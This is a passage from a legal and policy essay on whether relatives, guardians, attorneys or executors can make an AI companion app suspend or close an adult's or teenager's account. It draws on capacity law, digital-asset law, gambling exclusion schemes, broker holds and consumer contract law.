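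Closing the account can set off a crisis. A.F. testified that her son attacked her when she took his phone to look for clues. A provider should tell the parent when the account will close, so an adult can be at home. It should also tell the teenager why the account closed and where to find help.

### Mara at 15

Suppose Mara is 15 and her mother sends the email. Her mother has a parent's authority, but her brother still has none, even if he is 22 and more worried than anyone.

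The provider should check its own age rules before it examines the mother's papers. Replika's terms require users to be adults, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. If Mara's app has a similar rule, the provider can act because she is too young to use it, whether the report comes from her mother, her brother or anyone else.

If the app does admit teenagers, the mother has to show that the account is Mara's. A birth certificate proves that she has a daughter but does not connect the daughter to an account under an invented name, like the one A.F.'s son allegedly used. A payment receipt, or a code sent to Mara's registered email address, would be better evidence. The provider could meanwhile suspend the account, which is easy to reverse, and ask Mara for her side before closing it. It should keep the chats for now and decline to send them to her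 mother.

COPPA would not help Mara's mother get the data deleted. If Mara were 12, her mother could review the chats and order the provider to erase them, and the provider would have much less room to weigh Mara's privacy against the request.

### Capacity is judged one decision at a time

When Mara turns 18, her parents normally lose their authority, however dependent she is. Someone else can decide for her only if she arranged it or if she legally lacks capacity. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make it. The same person may therefore be able to choose where to live but unable to manage an investment.

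Two linked judgments from February 2019 applied this test to the internet. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mental capacity for handling the internet* (2019) describes Mr A as a man with a learning disability, and its companion post, *Mental capacity for social media and the internet* (2019), describes Miss B as a woman in her thirties with a learning disability and epilepsy. Mr Justice Cobb held that using the internet was a separate decision, not part of a wider one about care or contact with other people. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Re A* (2019), he feared that including it in those wider decisions would take away freedom that matters a great deal to disabled people.

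He then listed what a person must be able to understand. Other people may share a picture or message more widely than the sender intended, and privacy settings can limit this. Offensive posts may upset others. Strangers online may lie about who they are, and some may exploit the user. Looking at extreme material may lead to trouble with the police. He concluded that Mr A lacked capacity to make this decision. He made only an interim finding about Miss B, so that she could first get help to gain capacity.

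The judge deliberately left addiction off the list. He accepted that internet use can be addictive and harmful, but reasoned that "many capacitous internet users do not specifically consider this risk", or are indifferent to it. A test that included addiction would demand more of disabled people than of everyone else. A relative therefore cannot show that Mara lacks capacity by pointing to her failure to take the risk of dependence seriously.

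Cobb's list may need changes for a companion app, because he was thinking about people who meet other people online. The Court of Appeal, in Miss B's case later that year, treated the list as guidance that judges should adapt to the facts. For Mara, the relevant information might include that the companion is software, that its statements can be false, that the company stores what she types and that the subscription costs money. Dependence arguably belongs there too, because it is a central risk of a companion but not of the internet as a whole. But the judge's objection about equal treatment would still apply. It seems better to ask whether Mara can understand the effects on her own life, such as lost sleep or a lost job, than whether she accepts her brother's word for them.

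Even a finding of incapacity need not lead to a ban. Garden Court Chambers' *Re A* (2019) describes an "internet access and safety" care plan for Mr A. A similar plan for a companion user could set hours or a spending limit and leave the account open.

### Guardians and digital accounts

In the United States, a court can appoint a guardian for an adult who cannot make certain decisions. Nearly every state has also passed a version of a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. It covers what guardians, agents, trustees and executors can do with online accounts. These are all fiduciaries, people whom the law obliges to act in another person's interest. Triage Cancer's *Estate Planning State Laws* lists the versions by state.

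The Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2023) allows a guardian to ask a provider to suspend or terminate an account "for good cause". The guardian must send certified copies of the court order and of the letters of guardianship, the official proof of appointment. The provider can also ask for evidence linking the account to the user. It has 60 days to comply with a termination request, and if it does not, the guardian can ask a court to order compliance.

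The Act's definition of an account is broad enough to cover a chatbot, because it includes any arrangement under terms of service in which a company stores a user's data or provides services. But the drafters seem to have had unused accounts in mind. A provider may refuse to close an account if it knows of any lawful access after the request arrived. Someone who depends on a companion chatbot will probably log in the same evening, which gives the provider a ground for refusing. The provision is a sensible protection against false claims of incapacity, but it also means that a guardian will often need a court order to close the accounts of the users whose families are most worried about them.

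The Act also does not define "good cause". A guardian could reasonably cite heavy spending, threats to the user's health, or messages that encourage a delusion. Disapproval of an AI boyfriend should not be enough. Under the Act, guardians owe duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, and have no greater rights over an account than the user had. The Act provides for disclosure, suspension and termination but has no procedure for erasing chats, so a guardian who wants deletion needs authority from privacy law or the court's order.

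### Powers of attorney, privacy agents and executors

Mara could also have used a power of attorney to authorise someone to make certain decisions for her. Under Washington's Act, the holder can request termination by sending the document, if it gives them authority over the account. To read her messages, the holder must certify under penalty of perjury that the power is still in effect. The document must also expressly grant authority over the content of her electronic communications, so a general form about bank accounts and property is not enough.

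While Mara has capacity, she can revoke a power of attorney or contradict its holder. If her brother presents one she signed three years ago, the provider should ask her before acting on it. Washington's Act allows the provider to tell the user about such a request, and a good provider would almost always do so.

Privacy law offers a narrower and cheaper route. Under California's consumer privacy law, residents can authorise an agent to ask a business to delete their data. The business may require signed permission and ask the user to confirm it directly. This would suit a user who wants to leave but cannot face opening the app again. A signed sentence from Mara would support her brother's request better than a long account of her habits. Her permission to delete the data would not cover closing the account unless she added that, and the provider should confirm the permission with her privately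 in case her brother dictated it.

An executor, who settles a dead person's affairs, has a stronger legal claim to close an account than to see its contents. Washington's Act requires a certified death certificate and proof of appointment. An executor who meets the conditions can get a record of whom the user communicated with and when. To get the messages themselves, the executor needs the user's earlier consent or a court's direction. A choice the user made through a provider's online tool overrides a contrary instruction in a will. Executors should be slow to ask for deletion, particularly if the family has questions about the death, because the chats may be the only record of what the AI wrote.

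### What providers ask for

Established software companies have had longer to write procedures for users who can no longer manage their accounts. Adobe's *Close account due to death, incapacitation, or incarceration* has the clearest procedure. The requester gives the account's email address, uploads documents such as medical evidence or a power of attorney, and states whether they can prove their authority to decide for the account holder. Adobe replies within seven business days. Its list of acceptable documents is loose, and a doctor's letter alone would show that someone is ill but not who may decide for them. Still, relatives can see from the page how to begin a request.

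Discord has a help page for "deceased or incapacitated users", but the proof it lists for requesters writing from an email address other than the user's includes a death certificate or coroner's report, which the guardian of a living person cannot supply. A requester who can open the user's email faces almost no check. Discord suggests resetting the password, and it will begin deletion after a confirmation sent from the account's email address. This makes deletion easy for a widow, but also for a controlling partner who knows the password. Facebook has a request form that covers the accounts of medically incapacitated people as well as those who have died.

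OpenAI has a page with instructions for relatives of a ChatGPT user who has died. Relatives can ask the support team to delete the account even if they cannot access the user's email, and OpenAI reviews any disputed charge separately. The page has no procedure for guardians, holders of a power of attorney or users who have lost capacity. A guardian could still write to support, but the "ownership review" that OpenAI offers to people locked out of an account does not fit a guardian's request well, because the guardian does not claim to own the account.

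An AI provider could easily fill this gap by publishing a form that asks for the court order or other document, the decisions it covers, evidence linking the user to the account, and the action requested. Staff should confirm a court order with the court, using contact details they find themselves, since a forger can put any telephone number on a letterhead. Medical records should be optional when a court has already decided the matter, because the provider does not need that sensitive information.

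### What a provider may tell the requester

A provider can discuss its procedures with anyone, but it should be far more careful about confirming that a particular person has an account. Under European data protection law, that fact is personal data, and disclosing it requires a lawful basis. Membership of a romance or sex-chat app may also reveal something about a person's sex life, information that the law protects more strictly. The provider can safely tell an unverified requester that it has received the message and will review it, but cannot say whether the person uses the service.

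In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages without the consent of someone entitled to give it. The Act lets these companies give other records, such as log-in times, to private parties, though state privacy laws or a company's own promises may still forbid that.

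It is unsettled how far the 1986 Act covers chats with an AI. Congress wrote it for messages that one person sends to another through a company, but Mara's messages go to software the company runs. A provider might argue that it is the recipient and can therefore consent to disclosure. The Act's protection for stored material also depends partly on whether the company may use the contents for purposes beyond storage and processing, and many AI companies train models on chats. Providers would still be unwise to treat these doubts as permission to disclose, because a user who confides in a companion does not expect the company to forward the conversation to her family.

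Washington's Act makes the same distinction between content and other records. A guardian is entitled to most of an incapacitated person's digital assets and to a "catalogue" of communications, which lists the correspondents and the times. The guardian normally needs a court order to see the content. For a companion app, the catalogue might show one correspondent and thousands of timestamps. That could be enough to prove, without anyone reading her messages, that Mara talks to the app for five hours every night.

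The requester's own confidentiality has limits too. In Europe, Mara could ask the provider for the data it holds about her, which might include her brother's email. The provider can withhold parts to protect his rights, but it should not promise him that she will never find out.

### Mara under guardianship

Suppose Mara is 34 again, an illness has affected her understanding, and a court has appointed her brother as her guardian. He sends the same email with the court order attached.

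The provider has to check which decisions the court gave Mara's guardian. If the order covers only her finances, he can probably stop the $120 renewal, but the court may have left her the personal decision of whether to talk to a companion. The wording of state law can complicate this. One version of the model law, as PocketLaw reproduces it, gives the power to request suspension or termination to a guardian "with general authority to manage the assets" of the person. A guardian with authority over Mara's health and daily life, but not her property, might not have that power, even though health is the reason for the request.

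If the order covers the account, he still needs good cause. He could point to missed medication, or to her belief that the companion is a man who is coming to collect her. The provider should ask whether a spending limit or fixed hours have failed, and what Mara wants. Her wishes still matter even if she lacks the capacity to make this decision, and modern guardianship laws generally require guardians to consider them.

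The 60-day limit is too long for an emergency. At five hours a day, Mara could spend another 300 hours with the companion before the provider had to act, and each log-in might give the provider a reason to refuse. Her brother should ask for suspension at once and go back to the court if the provider declines. Suspension also suits a guardianship that may not last. If Mara recovers and the court restores her rights, she can decide for herself whether to close the account, as long as her chats are still there.

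## When a relative has no legal authority

Suppose Mara is 34, has full capacity and has told her brother that she wants to keep the companion. He has seen her miss two weeks of work, stop answering her friends and lose her temper when he mentions the app. He has no court order or signed permission from her, so he can only describe what he has seen when he writes to the provider.

### What an outsider can do to a contract

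Under the doctrine of privity, the brother can't end the contract because he isn't a party to it. There is an exception for contracts that benefit an outsider. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit him and the contract identifies him. American courts ask whether the parties intended to benefit the outsider. Neither rule would let the brother cancel what the provider promised Mara.

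In many countries, a relative who signs in with the account holder's password and deletes the account without permission commits an offence.

Mara's brother takes a smaller risk if he presses the provider to break its contract with her. In English law since *Lumley v Gye* (1853), a person who knowingly persuades someone to break a contract can be liable to the other party, but a court is unlikely to hold a brother liable for an honest warning. If the terms allow the provider to suspend Mara's account, suspending it breaks no contract, so what the brother can achieve depends on the provider's powers.

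### The provider's power to suspend

Consumer terms usually give the provider several grounds for suspension. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, allowed it to suspend or end a person's access if they broke its rules, if the law required it, or if their use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. The last ground seems wide enough to cover harm to Mara herself, since she would be a user too, though the drafters were probably thinking of fraud and abuse.

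Suppose Mara's companion app has a similar clause that says "We may suspend your account if your use may harm you or others." Her brother's email does not satisfy this clause, because the provider has to form its own view and his email is one piece of evidence. But "may harm" is a very low bar, since almost any heavy use may harm someone. Mara's protection therefore has to come mostly from outside the clause.

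In the European Union, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 provides that a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company end the contract at its discretion when the consumer has no such right, or keep money for services it has not yet supplied. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses the same basic test. A clause that let the provider close Mara's account at its discretion and keep her $80 would be very hard to defend. A clause allowing a short suspension on a stated safety ground would be much easier to defend if the provider had to give reasons and refund the lost days, which would be $4.60 for two weeks of a $120 annual subscription.

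English courts also look at how a company uses its discretion under a contract. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an employer refused to pay a widow a death benefit after an internal inquiry reached a damaging conclusion about how her husband died. The Supreme Court held that the employer had to decide rationally, on the relevant considerations, and that such a serious finding needed stronger evidence. Courts are less willing to apply this rule to a plain right to terminate, but a provider that suspended Mara because of one email, without asking her anything, would make much the same mistake.

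American law gives the user less protection. Most states imply a duty of good faith in every contract, which can stop a company from using its discretion dishonestly or for an improper purpose. But that duty generally can't override clear wording, so a user has little basis for challenging a termination if the terms allow it "at any time, for any reason". A provider that suspended every user whose relative mentioned a mental illness might still face a disability discrimination claim.

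The provider can therefore act on the brother's warning if it investigates first and keeps the measure short. Whether it should do so depends on how much weight a relative's view deserves.

### The case for listening to relatives

Relatives often see the harm first. The provider has Mara's messages, but her brother knows about her missed work, her friends and what she was like a year ago. If the provider ignores him, it loses information it could not get elsewhere.

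But the brother may see the harm without knowing its cause. Mara may have stopped working because she is depressed, and may talk to the app because it is the only company she can manage. Huntington notes in *AI Companions and Family Law* that New York State's Office for the Aging gives AI companions to older adults, who report positive experiences. A visiting son might see only a mother who talks to a machine all day. So the brother's report is good evidence about Mara's life, but a poor guide to how closing the account would affect her.

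A second argument is that dependence weakens choice. If Mara finds it hard to stop, her dependence may be why she wants to keep the account. Huntington argues that the law already intervenes in close relationships because attachment makes people vulnerable and unequal power lets others exploit that vulnerability. On this view, the power imbalance between an AI company and its users calls for similar intervention.

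Family law is an awkward model for the brother's case, though. It mostly protects people from the stronger party in a relationship, through courts and public agencies, and it does not let a man end his adult sister's marriage because he thinks her husband is bad for her. Even when someone made an agreement under undue influence, the law normally lets that person decide whether to undo it. Huntington's argument is a much stronger case for rules that bind providers than for a relatives' veto.

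The brother could also argue that the provider isn't neutral. Huntington notes that most companies in this market exist to make money from relationships, and a company that wants Mara to renew has a reason to conclude that she is fine. That incentive is a little weaker when she has already paid for the year, because her five hours a day use the provider's computing power without bringing in extra money. But the provider still wants her to renew for $120 next year and to buy whatever else it can sell her before then.

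The company's conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else decide, but that need not be the brother. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* recommends stronger state oversight of gambling companies, which have the same conflict, backed by penalties such as the loss of a licence.

Providers also cannot easily claim to be defending the user's relationship from interference, since they interfere with it themselves. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes how Replika removed sexual roleplay in February 2023 and users returned to companions they found "cold" and "distant". OpenAI changed ChatGPT's personality in April 2025 and reversed the change within days. If a product manager can alter Mara's companion overnight, the company is poorly placed to tell her brother that nobody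 may interfere with the relationship.

Lange's own argument counts against making the provider obey relatives. Lange argues that the norms of a personal relationship, such as commitment, presuppose that no outsider can dictate how either party behaves or replace one of them while the relationship supposedly continues. AI companions don't meet this condition because the provider can do both without having to answer for it within the relationship. A rule that made the provider obey relatives would give a second outsider power over the companion and leave Mara with even less say.

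### The case against obeying them

Adults with capacity are entitled to make choices that their families think are bad. If five hours a day with a chatbot were enough to override Mara's decision, it would be hard to explain why five hours of video games or television were not. But a message asking whether she is all right would still respect her choice, and a pause of a few days is less clearly ruled out than closing her account.

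Privacy is a more practical problem, because testing the brother's claim properly might require someone at the company to read months of Mara's conversations about sex, illness and family quarrels, most of them unrelated to his complaint. A relative could cause that intrusion with a single email. The provider can reduce it by asking Mara first and checking account records, such as spending or abandoned attempts to cancel, before anyone opens a chat. But account records reveal little about harm, so a provider that respects her privacy will often have to act without being sure.

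Many relatives will also be sincere but wrong. Some will have read an alarming article, and others will find the idea of an AI boyfriend disgusting. Suspending an account on a mistaken report can do serious harm to someone who relies on the companion to get through the night, even if every message is restored a few days later. The usual answer, that all warning systems produce false alarms and that these do little harm when the measure is reversible, overlooks such users.

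Some requesters will be abusers. Controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or family member has been a criminal offence in England and Wales since 2015, and common signs include cutting the victim off from other people and monitoring what they do online. Closing a victim's companion account would isolate them further by removing a companion app they talk to, and would show them that the abuser can reach into a private account. Supporters of family requests can fairly reply that most people who write to a provider are probably not abusers, and that ignoring every family would do a lot of harm in order to stop a few. That is a good reason to read the emails, but it does not justify doing what the sender asks before anyone has spoken to the user.

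The last group is people whose families have rejected them, perhaps for being gay or for leaving a religion. They may rely on a companion because their relatives stopped speaking to them, and those relatives may see it as part of what went wrong. A rule that favoured families would do the most harm to people with the least reason to trust theirs. Huntington notes a real opposing concern, that some companions try to isolate users from other people. A provider should fix that in the product for every user, because letting a hostile father close the account would not give his daughter anyone else to talk to.

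None of the arguments for listening to the brother justifies letting him decide. Gambling and finance offer two ways to use a relative's warning while leaving the decision to someone else.

### Family exclusion orders in Singapore

In Singapore, relatives can apply to have a person barred from gambling even if that person objects. The National Council on Problem Gambling (NCPG), whose members include psychiatrists, social workers and lawyers, handles the applications. The *Casino Control Act 2006* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2006) provides for these family exclusion orders, so casinos don't have to rely on their own terms to exclude someone.

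NCPG's *Apply Family Exclusion Order* sets out the procedure. A spouse, parent, child or sibling may apply if the gambling has caused serious harm to the family. The applicant can upload evidence such as bank statements, pawn tickets, loan sharks' notes or police reports of family violence. The council makes contact within three working days and usually holds a hearing about two weeks after the application.

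The gambler receives a summons that names the applicant, and may consent to the order or object. A committee of assessors hears the case. If the gambler objects but doesn't attend the hearing, the committee can decide without them. The applicant learns the result by courier the next working day. An order covers both of the country's casinos, jackpot rooms in private clubs, and online betting with Singapore Pools, the state-owned lottery operator. The applicant can't pick only one of these. The council also has a procedure for revoking an order.

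The council may make a provisional order before the hearing if there is serious harm to the family and further harm is imminent, according to the Ministry of Social and Family Development's page *Apply Family Exclusion Order*.

Relatives use the scheme steadily but not often. MSF's *Statistics on casino exclusion orders* (2018) counted about 2,200 family orders in force at the end of 2017. NCPG's *Statistics As at 31 December 2022* counted 3,147, compared with more than 183,000 casino self-exclusions. It also recorded 214 applications that year, up from 153 in 2020. Siblings made up 22% of applicants, in a breakdown dated both 2019 and 2022, so an application from the brother would not be unusual. NCPG's *Term Report 2021* gives 3,230 orders in June 2023 and 300 applicant families in the year to October 2023, a rise of 68%. The council had just put the application form online and extended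 the orders beyond casinos, which probably explains much of the increase.

Families can also ask for a limit on a relative's casino visits, but hardly any do. At the end of 2022, 43 family visit limits were in force, about one for every 73 exclusion orders. People who apply to the state may have already tried milder measures at home, or they may want the gambling to stop altogether, as Mara's brother wants the chats to stop. Either way, providers should not expect relatives to ask for the mildest measure that would work.

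Penalties for gamblers have become harsher. AsiaOne's *New and stricter laws on casinos and licensees regulation* (2026) reports that since 21 September 2026 a person who exceeds a family visit limit has risked up to a year in jail or a fine of up to S$10,000. About five people a year exceeded their limits between 2010 and 2023, when doing so was not a crime. Prosecutors can now also charge people who break a family exclusion order if they should reasonably have known about it. Rules for chatbots should not copy these criminal penalties, because making it a crime for Mara to talk to a companion would punish the person the measure was supposed to protect.

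### Do imposed exclusions work?

The evidence is encouraging but limited. The German paper cites early results from Kotter and colleagues in which people excluded by others cut their gambling about as much as people who had excluded themselves. This matters for Mara because it counts against the common belief that people change only if they choose to. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the paper asks why the people excluded by others had not excluded themselves.

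A Swiss study, *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, followed excluded gamblers and a control group. The excluded gamblers gambled less often, for less time and with less money, and the improvement persisted at 12 months. Swiss exclusions can be voluntary or imposed, so the result does not isolate the effect of a family's request. *Responsible gambling among older adults* describes three gamblers in Singapore whose relatives had used the scheme, and reports that strict enforcement compelled them to abstain. Three people are too few to establish how well the scheme works.

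Some people also keep gambling after they are excluded. In one study cited by *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, about a third of people who had excluded themselves returned to a venue on their own list within two years. Others gamble where the order does not apply. In *COS 2022*, Faisal Manap (2022) told Singapore's parliament about a woman under both a self-exclusion and a family order who still spent thousands of dollars at Singapore Pools. The minister had worried that wider bans would push gambling underground. Later that year the orders began to cover Singapore Pools' online service, though its betting shops are not on the council's list.

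Excluding someone from a companion app would be far harder to enforce than excluding them from a casino. Singapore has two casinos, and guards check identity at the door. Mara could open an account with another companion in five minutes, under any name, and might choose one with weaker safeguards. If her account were closed, she would lose the companion's memory of her but could still use other companions.

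### When the user has to agree

Macau is more cautious than Singapore. Focus Gaming News' *Macau casino exclusion applications up 67% in 2025* explains that the gambler must confirm a relative's request for exclusion. Relatives and other third parties made 124 of the 952 applications that year. The rule protects gamblers from mistaken requests, but it doesn't help those who refuse to admit a problem, which is the case the brother cares about.

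Agreement can also be less free than it looks. In Singapore, employers may exclude foreign workers from casinos with the workers' consent. Tan (2026), in *Rise in foreign workers’ exclusions from gambling in S’pore*, reports that about 155,000 exclusions of foreign workers are in force each year and that employers made two-thirds of them. One construction company encourages workers to exclude themselves before they sign their contracts, and 95% do. The company says this is voluntary. Laavanya Kathiravelu, a sociologist quoted by Tan, sees such exclusions as positive only if employers are open about them and do not coerce workers into consenting. A worker who owes a recruiter thousands of dollars would find it hard to refuse. Mara might be in a similar position if she lived in her brother's flat, so her pressing the confirmation button would not prove that she had agreed freely.

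### Trusted contacts and holds in American finance

FINRA, which writes rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires firms to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact, someone the firm may call if it is worried about the customer. The customer chooses the person and can decline to name anyone. AltsWire's *FINRA proposes changes to combat fraud and protect senior investors* notes that the contact gets no power of attorney and can't make transactions. If Mara had named her brother as her trusted contact, the firm could ask him whether she seemed well, but he could not tell it to sell her shares.

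Customers may not always understand what they are agreeing to when they name a trusted contact. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, wants clear disclosure and pointed to FINRA's findings that some firms had not told customers in writing when they might call the contact. Disclosure would matter even more for a companion app, because a call to a relative could reveal that the user has an AI lover.

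The second tool is a temporary hold under FINRA Rule 2165. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over and, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* explains, younger adults who the firm reasonably believes have an impairment. If the firm also reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting such a customer, it may pause a payment or a trade, but it is not required to. A relative's call can help the firm reach a reasonable belief, but the firm must hold that belief itself.

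According to Bressler's *FINRA proposes rule changes designed to help member firms combat financial exploitation*, a hold initially lasts up to 15 business days, during which the firm must immediately start an internal review. The firm can add ten business days if the review supports its suspicion of exploitation, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or 11 weeks. Within two business days of starting a hold, the firm must notify the trusted contact and the people authorised to deal on the account, but it can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation.

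Holds have tended to get longer. The limit was 25 business days until 2021, when FINRA asked to extend it and to let holds cover securities trades (SEC, 2021). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* proposed a new maximum of 145 business days, or about 29 weeks. FINRA (2026) filed that change with the SEC in August 2026, with three further extensions of 30 business days if the authorities need more time. It also proposed a "speed bump" of up to ten business days for customers of any age whom the firm reasonably believes to be victims of fraud.

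Chris Iacovella, who heads a trade association for financial firms, objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who had done nothing wrong. His objection has some force, because a delayed transfer can make someone lose a house purchase, and each extension looks reasonable to an official who needs only a little more time. A suspension clause for companion apps should set an end date from the start.

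### What carries over to a companion

| Feature | Singapore family order | American broker's hold | Mara's companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A close relative | The firm | A relative could warn, but the provider would have to act |
| What triggers it | Serious harm to the family | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a protected customer | Harm to Mara herself, with no agreed measure |
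| Who decides | A committee outside the casino | The firm, with reports to authorities for the longest holds | The company that sells her the product |
| What stops | Listed forms of gambling | One payment or trade | Every conversation with the companion |
| How it ends | Revocation | A fixed time limit | Whatever the terms provide |

A harmful attachment leaves no evidence comparable to a gambling loss on a bank statement or the sum missing after a stolen transfer. Neither Mara's $120 nor her hours would settle whether her attachment was harmful, and her missed work could have several causes. A committee in Singapore can usually begin with a number that both sides accept, whereas in Mara's case the two sides would first have to argue about whether anything was wrong.

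Lawmakers can write a test that includes emotional harm. ClubsNSW's *Third party Exclusion in Clubs & Pubs* (2025), an industry summary of plans in New South Wales, describes a government panel that could exclude a gambler if it was "reasonably satisfied" of a significant risk of physical, psychological, emotional or financial harm and found exclusion to be in the person's best interest. That test would fit Mara's case better than Singapore's. If she lives alone and pays her own bills, her brother would probably fail Singapore's test because he is worried but has not suffered serious harm. But the New South Wales test depends heavily on having a panel to apply it. A support agent with a queue of tickets could not confidently judge a stranger's best interest.

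The comparison with brokers doesn't fit well either. A broker who pauses a transfer is usually protecting a customer from somebody else. Mara's brother alleges that the product itself is harming her, so the provider would be judging its own conduct. Brokers also have no general power to hold a trade just because a customer is choosing foolishly. By analogy, a provider would have a much stronger case for pausing a payment if a scammer were using the companion to drain Mara's savings than for pausing her conversations because she has too many.

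Two features carry over fairly well. One is the hearing, or at least the principle that Mara learns what someone has alleged and can answer before anything lasting happens. The other is the trusted contact. A companion app could invite users to name someone when they sign up and explain exactly when it would contact them. Mara could also choose in advance what that person may trigger, such as a three-day pause if both of them have agreed that things have gone wrong. This would avoid most of the conflict over autonomy, because Mara would have granted the power herself. But the people who would benefit most may never name anyone.

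### The worried brother

Suppose the brother is right to be frightened. The provider thanks him and tells him how it handles such reports and where families can get help, without confirming that Mara has an account. It then writes to her privately to say that somebody has raised a concern about her work and friendships, and asks how she is.

If she replies that she took two weeks off after a funeral and is back at work, the provider should leave the account open. Her brother may still think she is wrong, but he has no better claim to decide than she does. If she replies that she has tried to stop three times, she can ask for limits or closure herself, and her brother's authority no longer matters. If she doesn't reply, the provider should not treat her silence as consent. Singapore's committee can decide in a gambler's absence because it is independent, has issued a summons and has seen evidence,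 none of which is true of a companion company.

The provider should suspend the user's account without her agreement only if it has a specific reason to fear serious harm, such as her own messages or details in the relative's email that it can check. It should then tell her why, when access will return and how to object before then. Even if the provider does nothing, the email is still a record that it was warned, which may affect its liability if she later comes to harm.

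The brother will probably find this frustrating, but he can still ask Mara to name him as a contact, take her to a doctor if she will go, or apply to a court if he has good reason to doubt her capacity. If he thinks her life is in danger, he should call the emergency services, who, unlike the provider, can send someone to her home.

### The controlling brother

Now suppose he checks her phone, decides whom she may see and has found out that she talks to the companion about him. He sends the same email. Some details might raise suspicion, such as a demand for transcripts, a request not to tell Mara, or more interest in deletion than in her health. But these details don't reliably identify an abuser, because a frightened man might include any of them and a careful abuser would leave them out.

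So the provider should answer both brothers the same way. The controlling brother does not learn whether Mara has an account, see her chats, or get anything closed or deleted. Mara receives a private question, which should appear inside the app after she signs in, because he may read her email. Its wording should be harmless if he is looking over her shoulder, and it could let her say that someone else can see her messages.

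After emailing the provider, a brother may stand beside his sister while she asks for closure herself. The provider can't refuse an adult's request just because her brother wrote first, but his email is a good reason to confirm the request through a channel she controls before erasing anything. A trusted contact would not necessarily help, because her brother might have forced her to name him. Companion apps that use trusted contacts should therefore also adopt the brokers' exception, which lets a firm leave out a contact it suspects.

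## What the provider owes a dependent user under contract and consumer law

The provider owed Mara several duties before her brother wrote to it. Most began when she paid her $120 and would apply even if nobody complained about her account.

### Reasonable care and skill

In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 adds a term to every consumer service contract requiring the business to perform the service with reasonable care and skill. According to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), the test concerns how the business does the work, not the result. So the provider of a companion app does not break the term just because a user is still lonely after several months. It might break the term even if the user felt better, for example by releasing a new model without checking how it answers people in distress.

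The Act does not define reasonable care. Courts look at industry standards and codes of practice, and a customer can expect less from a cheap service than from an expensive one. Companion apps have few settled standards, so a court would probably ask what careful providers already do. Mara could point to the tests by De Freitas and colleagues, in which Flourish did not manipulate users who said goodbye.

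If the provider breaks the term, Mara can demand that it perform the service again, but this is little use if she wants to use the service less. Failing that, she can have a price reduction, normally the difference in value between what she paid for and what she got. If four months of careless service were worth $10 instead of $40, she would be due $30. She could also claim damages. English courts rarely compensate people for distress caused by a broken contract, but they make an exception where the purpose of the contract was pleasure or peace of mind. The classic case, *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), concerned a miserable skiing holiday. A contract for a companion that offers comfort fits the exception fairly well, though awards are usually small.

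Under the Act, anything a business tells a customer about its service also becomes part of the contract if the customer takes it into account when buying the service or making a later decision about it. Suppose the companion writes "I'll always be here for you" and Mara renews partly for that reason. The provider would argue that this was role-play, but it could not easily deny responsibility for the words just because software wrote them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

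Californian law matters to many users because Replika and Paradot choose it in their terms. Courts there also expect someone who agrees to perform a service to do it with care. Contracts under Californian law carry an implied duty of good faith, which English law generally lacks. This duty gives Mara limited help because it mainly protects each side's benefit from the bargain, and she is getting the hours of conversation she bought. Germany's civil code may help her more, since a contract there can also oblige each side to consider the other's interests, including health.

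### Terms that make users responsible for their own safety

The terms of all five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues audited implied that users are solely responsible for how the service works, including what the model writes and their own safety. In their store listings, Paradot offered "solace", Replika offered better mental well-being and HiWaifu offered a "Virtual Wife". A company that sells care will find it harder to justify expecting adults to look after themselves than one that sells spreadsheets.

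How much these terms protect the provider depends heavily on which jurisdiction's law applies. The wording in this table is typical and does not come from any one app.

| Term | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|
| "You are solely responsible for your own safety." | No defence to a claim that the provider's negligence injured her | May defeat a claim for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence |
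| "We provide the app as is." | Cannot remove the duty of care and skill | Can remove many implied promises |
| "Our liability is limited to $100." | Cannot limit liability for negligent injury, or stop Mara recovering her $120 where she is entitled to it | Cannot limit liability for deliberate injury |

Under British law, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Personal injury includes any impairment of a person's mental condition. Mara's agreement to such a term would not by itself mean that she had accepted the risk. The provider also could not avoid this rule by choosing Californian law if the contract had a close connection with the UK.

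She would still have to prove negligence and an injury. For purely psychological harm, English negligence law generally requires a recognised psychiatric illness, and chatbot dependence is not one. Medical evidence that the app had caused or worsened depression might be enough, but a record of her using it five hours a day would not.

California courts consider the kind of service when deciding whether to enforce a waiver of the right to sue. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to sign one before admitting him. The state's supreme court refused to enforce it because hospital care affects the public interest. Courts there usually do enforce waivers for gyms and sports. A companion marketed as entertainment is more like a gym, but if the provider advertises it as mental health support, it looks more like a hospital and a court could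 refuse to enforce the provider's disclaimer.

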